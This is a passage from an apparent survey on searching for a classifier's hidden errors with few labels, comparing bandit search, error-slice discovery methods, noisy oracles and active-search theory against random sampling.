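The rule finds about 10.7 errors on average, more than three times what random sampling finds and less than half of what a search with perfect knowledge of the regions would find. Few searches find close to that number. About half find 15 or more, and in the 36% that fail to detect either rich region, the rule finds fewer errors on average than random sampling.

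Exploring more makes the search more reliable but lowers the average. Using two labels per region raises the chance of exposing a rich region to 0.87, but it leaves only 20 labels for sampling that region, and the expected total falls to about 7.9.

### How the gain disappears

If the same 50 errors are spread evenly, with three in each of ten regions and two in each of the others, the rule finds about 2.6 errors, slightly fewer than random sampling. Each region has so few errors that finding one removes a large share of them, so the rule directs its next labels to regions where errors have become less likely. If the errors fall on cases at random, every rule finds exactly 3 on average, because each unlabelled case is equally likely to be an error whatever the earlier answers were.

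The gain also shrinks when there are more regions than labels. Suppose the searcher divides the same pool, with the same errors, into 200 regions of five cases, so that each rich region becomes ten small ones with two errors each. A rule that begins with one label per region, as UUB does, runs out of labels during the first round and finds 3 errors. A more flexible searcher could follow up each error at once by labelling the other four cases in its region. About 50 labels would go to exploring and find 2.5 errors, and the ten follow-up labels would find about 2 more. That makes 4.5 errors, which is better than 3 but far below the earlier 10.7.

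A very large budget also narrows the gap between guided search and random sampling. With 500 labels, random sampling finds 25 errors, and a searcher who knows the error-rich regions finds 40 there and about 4 elsewhere. That advantage is less than twofold, compared with eightfold at 60 labels. Guided search is therefore most useful when there are many more labels than regions but far fewer labels than items in the pool.

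### Do real errors gather in groups?

Most of the evidence for these searches comes from datasets in which researchers deliberately created clusters of errors, including three of the four that Lakkaraju and colleagues used. Han and colleagues created theirs by training the classifier on only three of six kinds of object. Removing a subgroup from the training data produces something like the two rich regions in the example, so these experiments show what a search can do when errors cluster, but not how often errors cluster in data that nobody has altered.

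The Amazon reviews are the main exception, but DSP's regions had about a third less entropy than random ones there too. In the example, the errors have an entropy of 2.2 bits, 46% less than the roughly 4.0 bits for 50 errors scattered at random over 20 equal regions. A 35% reduction would correspond to about 18 errors in each rich region instead of 20. DSP's reduction would therefore be enough for a useful search if its pools resembled the example's, but the number of regions and errors in them is unknown.

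Researchers who study error slices start with more information, because they have the true label of every case in a validation set. They know all of the model's errors on that set and ask whether those errors form groups. *GH-ESD* gives the usual definition, in which a group is an error slice if its average error exceeds the average over all cases by more than a set margin.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, look for a slice that has many errors and also hangs together. They convert each case to an embedding and link it to its nearest neighbours. The *compactness* of a group is the number of links inside it divided by the number of cases, so ten cases with 60 links among them score 6. Their algorithm then gives each case a weight w between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights to maximise

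Σ w(x) × loss(x) + λ × Σ w(x) × w(y) × link(x, y)

where the loss measures how wrong the model was on a case, and link(x, y) is 1 if y is one of x's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. A cap on the total weight limits the slice to a chosen share of the data, and the cases with the highest weights form the slice.

Yu and colleagues used dcbench, a benchmark for slice discovery, to measure how many of a slice's top ten cases belonged to the slice the method was supposed to find. The benchmark has three kinds of slice: correlation, rare and noisy.

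| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' method | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

Even the best method, given every label, got about half of its top ten picks right. A searcher with 60 labels should expect to identify a group's boundaries less accurately. The benchmark also can't show whether errors cluster naturally, because its slices were defined in advance from recorded attributes. Yu and colleagues similarly criticise it for missing failure patterns that the attributes don't capture. Their own algorithm would return a slice of the chosen size even if the errors were scattered at random, so a returned slice isn't evidence that a group exists.

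*HiBug2* (2025) cites several studies in which methods that cluster first and describe the clusters afterwards often failed to produce coherent slices. *GH-ESD* attributes part of the problem to all-or-nothing membership, which makes a slice's error rate sensitive to a few noisy cases. It instead scores how strongly each case fits a description and checks whether errors become more common as the fit improves. For the white dogs, that would mean testing whether paler dogs are misclassified more often, without setting a cutoff for "white".

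### Do the groups hold up when people check them?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slices lead people to true conclusions about a model. They trained an object detector on a large collection of everyday photographs and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on its results. Fifteen participants looked at the slices and described where they thought the model did badly, for example "stop signs in snow". For comparison, they also saw random samples of the model's errors.

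The researchers then checked 180 of these descriptions on a new selection of photographs. For each one, they used an image-and-text model to find photographs that might match, confirmed up to 40 by eye, and measured the detector's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if accuracy was more than a set margin lower than on typical photographs of the same object.

Participants were more often right when they saw slices than when they saw random errors. This is some of the best evidence that real errors share causes, because an arbitrary grouping would not have helped anyone predict failures on new photographs. But two other results make the slices look less trustworthy:

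- The number of photographs in a slice that fitted the participant's description had no significant association with whether the description was correct.
- Different participants often gave different descriptions of the same slice.

A coherent slice of errors can still mislead. Most misdetected stop signs may be outdoors, but so are most correctly detected ones, so the setting alone doesn't explain the errors. The same problem can arise when someone interprets the pattern in a region after a bandit search. Five errors among white chihuahuas suggest that the classifier has a fault with white chihuahuas, but the real cause might be the sofa they are lying on. Only new cases that separate the two explanations can show which is right.

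### Do the features separate the errors?

Errors that share a cause can still be scattered across regions if the searcher's features don't capture what the errors have in common. The worked example assumed that two regions contained 40 of the 50 errors. With poor features, the same errors would be spread almost evenly, and guided search would lose its advantage over random sampling.

Yu and colleagues found signs that straight-line distance is a weak guide to whether a group of images is coherent. They compared broad groups of face photographs, such as everyone with blond hair, with narrower ones, such as blond men. A good measure of coherence should improve as the group gets narrower. Compactness always improved, but variance, which depends on straight-line distances, sometimes got worse. Bansal and Weld's coverage utility and the k-means clusters also rely on straight-line distances. However,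 the test concerns groups of similar faces, which are not necessarily misclassified together.

A stronger set of features can come from another network. Dong, Zhang and Demartini (2020), in *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, search the cat and dog photographs with ResNet-50, trained beforehand on a large general collection of images:

1. Extract each photograph's features with ResNet-50 and group them by k-means into as many clusters as there are classes.
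2. Select the photographs whose cluster disagrees with the classifier's label.
3. Ask the oracle about these, starting with the ones that k-means found hardest to place.
4. Retrain ResNet-50 on the answers, let it label the remaining photographs, and select the new disagreements.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

In later rounds, the order of the questions depends on the network's uncertainty, its training loss and a score based on the photograph's nearest neighbours.

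The classifier under test was a small network trained without black cats. With an error-free oracle, the method found more errors than coverage search, most-uncertain sampling, UUB and random sampling. Coverage search and most-uncertain sampling came next, with about equal results, so UUB did worse than simply ranking by confidence.

The method's advantage probably comes from using a better classifier. A network trained on a large image collection already tells cats from dogs quite well, and when it disagrees with a small, biased network, the small one is usually wrong. Someone with such a network could use it instead of the faulty classifier. The method is more useful for auditing someone else's classifier, provided a strong general model exists for the same kind of data.

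The method also performed poorly on the most confident errors. Its accuracy was 81% at a confidence threshold of 0.65 and 85% at 0.75, then fell to 68% at 0.85 and 40% at 0.95. Dong and colleagues say the method performs better at higher thresholds, but their figures don't support this.

### Is the oracle right?

Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that the oracle never makes a mistake. When errors are rare, even a fairly reliable oracle can be a problem, because there are so many correct predictions it could mislabel as errors.

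Suppose the oracle in the worked example gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Random sampling still draws 3 errors and 57 correct predictions on average. The oracle recognises 2.7 of the errors and reports 5.7 of the correct predictions as errors, so about two thirds of the reported errors are false.

False reports also hurt the learning rule by sending it to the wrong regions. In step 1, about 0.8 rich regions and 2 other regions appear to contain errors on average, so most of the follow-up labels go to the other regions. The number of errors that the searcher draws and the oracle recognises falls from 10.7 to about 5.6. That is still twice the figure for random sampling, down from more than three times.

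Dong and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes on the cat and dog photographs by making a simulated oracle answer wrongly at fixed rates from 5% to 30%. At 30%, their method found about 320 errors, and the coverage search found fewer than 200. This may be because a network trained on many answers partly averages out the mistakes, while a search that estimates each cluster's error rate from a few answers can't. It is unclear from the paper whether the counts include correct predictions that the oracle wrongly reported as errors, which would inflate the counts when the oracle is often wrong.

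The researchers also simulated asking several workers about each photograph. This cut the number of labelled photographs to a third, and every method found fewer errors. Their own method did worse with fewer than 100 questions, which they attribute to a lack of correct examples at the start.

Asking again only about reported errors saves labels. In the worked example, the first round produces about 2.8 reports, 1.9 of them false. Asking a second, independent person about the reported cases takes about three labels and reduces the false reports to 0.2 on average, but it also loses about a tenth of the real ones.

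This remedy's weak point is its assumption that workers make mistakes independently. Dong and colleagues gave every photograph the same chance of a wrong label and left variation in difficulty to future work. Real workers make more mistakes on hard cases, and some of these may be the ones that fool the classifier. Two people could then give the same wrong answer, and the search would miss the errors it was meant to find.

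### Errors outside the chosen regions

Han and colleagues object that such searches examine only the part of the data with the highest expected utility and miss errors scattered thinly elsewhere. In the worked example, ten of the 50 errors lie outside the rich regions. With 60 labels, a searcher who knows the rich regions finds none of these ten, while random sampling finds 0.6 on average. The objection matters most to someone who wants to know about every kind of failure, or who fears that one of the scattered errors is the most harmful. Random sampling does little better with 60 labels, but it gives every error the same chance of being found.

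Han and colleagues conclude that a search should examine every confident prediction. Their method uses descriptions of all the test images, which cost more than labels.

Errors are also easy for any search to find in their experiment. Half the classes were missing from the training data, and 529 of the classifier's first 1,037 predictions, or 51%, were wrong labels for objects from those classes. Of the 100 images their method picked in the first round, 55 were of unseen classes. A random 100 from all the predictions would have contained about 51. The right comparison is with random images above the confidence threshold, where the share may be lower, but Han and colleagues don't report that share or compare their method with random sampling.

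They found more errors than UUB and the coverage search. But when the classifier was retrained on up to 500 of the chosen images, the coverage search's choices produced a better classifier because they were spread more evenly over the missing classes.

Errors that the pool itself leaves out don't affect the comparison, since random sampling from the same pool misses them too.

### What theory says about active search

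*Active search* is the problem of finding as many members of a rare class as possible with a limited number of tests. The rare items might be fraudulent payments, promising drug compounds or a classifier's errors. If the searcher has a probability model of where the items are, an optimal policy is to consider every possible sequence of future tests and answers before each test, then choose the test with the highest expected total of rare items found. The number of sequences grows too quickly to compute this for a realistic number of tests.

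Practical policies look only a few steps ahead, which can make them find fewer errors. Suppose a searcher has 11 labels and can spend them on many isolated cases, each with a 30% chance of being an error, or on a group of 11 near-identical cases that are either all errors, with probability 20%, or all correct. A policy that looks one step ahead always prefers an isolated case and expects to find 3.3 errors. Testing one case from the group first raises the expected total to 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × (10 × 0.3) = 4.6, because if that case is an error, the other ten are too. With only one label left, the isolated case would be the better choice. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* cites a proof that a policy looking a given number of steps ahead can do arbitrarily worse than one looking further.

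The hardness theorem in the same paper, described earlier, holds even for a search policy with a perfect model of the data. The proof lets the policy look up, with negligible computation, the exact probability that any case is a target given everything observed so far. The policy still fails because it almost never tests the few cases that encode where the other targets are.

Cheaper labels don't remove the difficulty of finding rare errors. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) considers a searcher who can also query a cheap oracle k times for each query to the expensive one. If the cheap oracle is always right and its finds count in full, the searcher's budget is in effect k + 1 times as large. The few targets can still be so hard to find that the larger budget makes no real difference unless k grows exponentially with the original budget.

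The theorem compares fast policies with the best possible policy in the worst case. It doesn't imply that fast policies lose to random sampling, and in the worked example a very crude rule beats random sampling comfortably. Nguyen and Garnett's look-ahead policy also did well in practice. But the theory does mean that no policy is guaranteed to beat random sampling on every pool. Any advantage must come from structure in the particular pool, and only data can show whether that structure exists.

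### Which papers tested against random sampling

Random sampling is the baseline that matters most, but of the four papers from 2017 to 2019 that propose a search, only the one by Lakkaraju and colleagues compared its search with drawing random cases from the pool. Vandenhof and Law tried choosing rules at random, but their workers could still rewrite the cases, so this doesn't show what labelling random cases would have found.

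The papers are harder to compare because they use different measures. Lakkaraju and colleagues used cumulative regret, which Bansal and Weld reject for this problem because every search ends with the same regret once the whole pool is labeled. That objection matters little when only 20% of the pool is labeled, since the searches can still differ widely. Bansal and Weld's coverage utility and the measure Maurer and Bennette proposed each reward something other than the number of errors, so a search can do better on one measure and worse on another. The table lists the baselines each paper used. The entry for Bennette and colleagues refers to their 2020 paper on adversarial distance.

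| Paper | Random sampling | Most-uncertain sampling | UUB | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) | Yes | Yes | Their own method | Cumulative regret |
| Bansal and Weld (2018) | No | Yes | Yes | Coverage utility |
| Maurer and Bennette (2018) | No | Yes | Yes | Facility-locations utility; standardised discovery ratio |
| Vandenhof and Law (2019) | No | No | Yes | Cumulative utility |
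| Dong and colleagues (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Number of errors found |
| Bennette and colleagues (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Standardised discovery ratio |
| Han and colleagues (2021) | No | No | Yes | Number of errors found; classifier quality after retraining |
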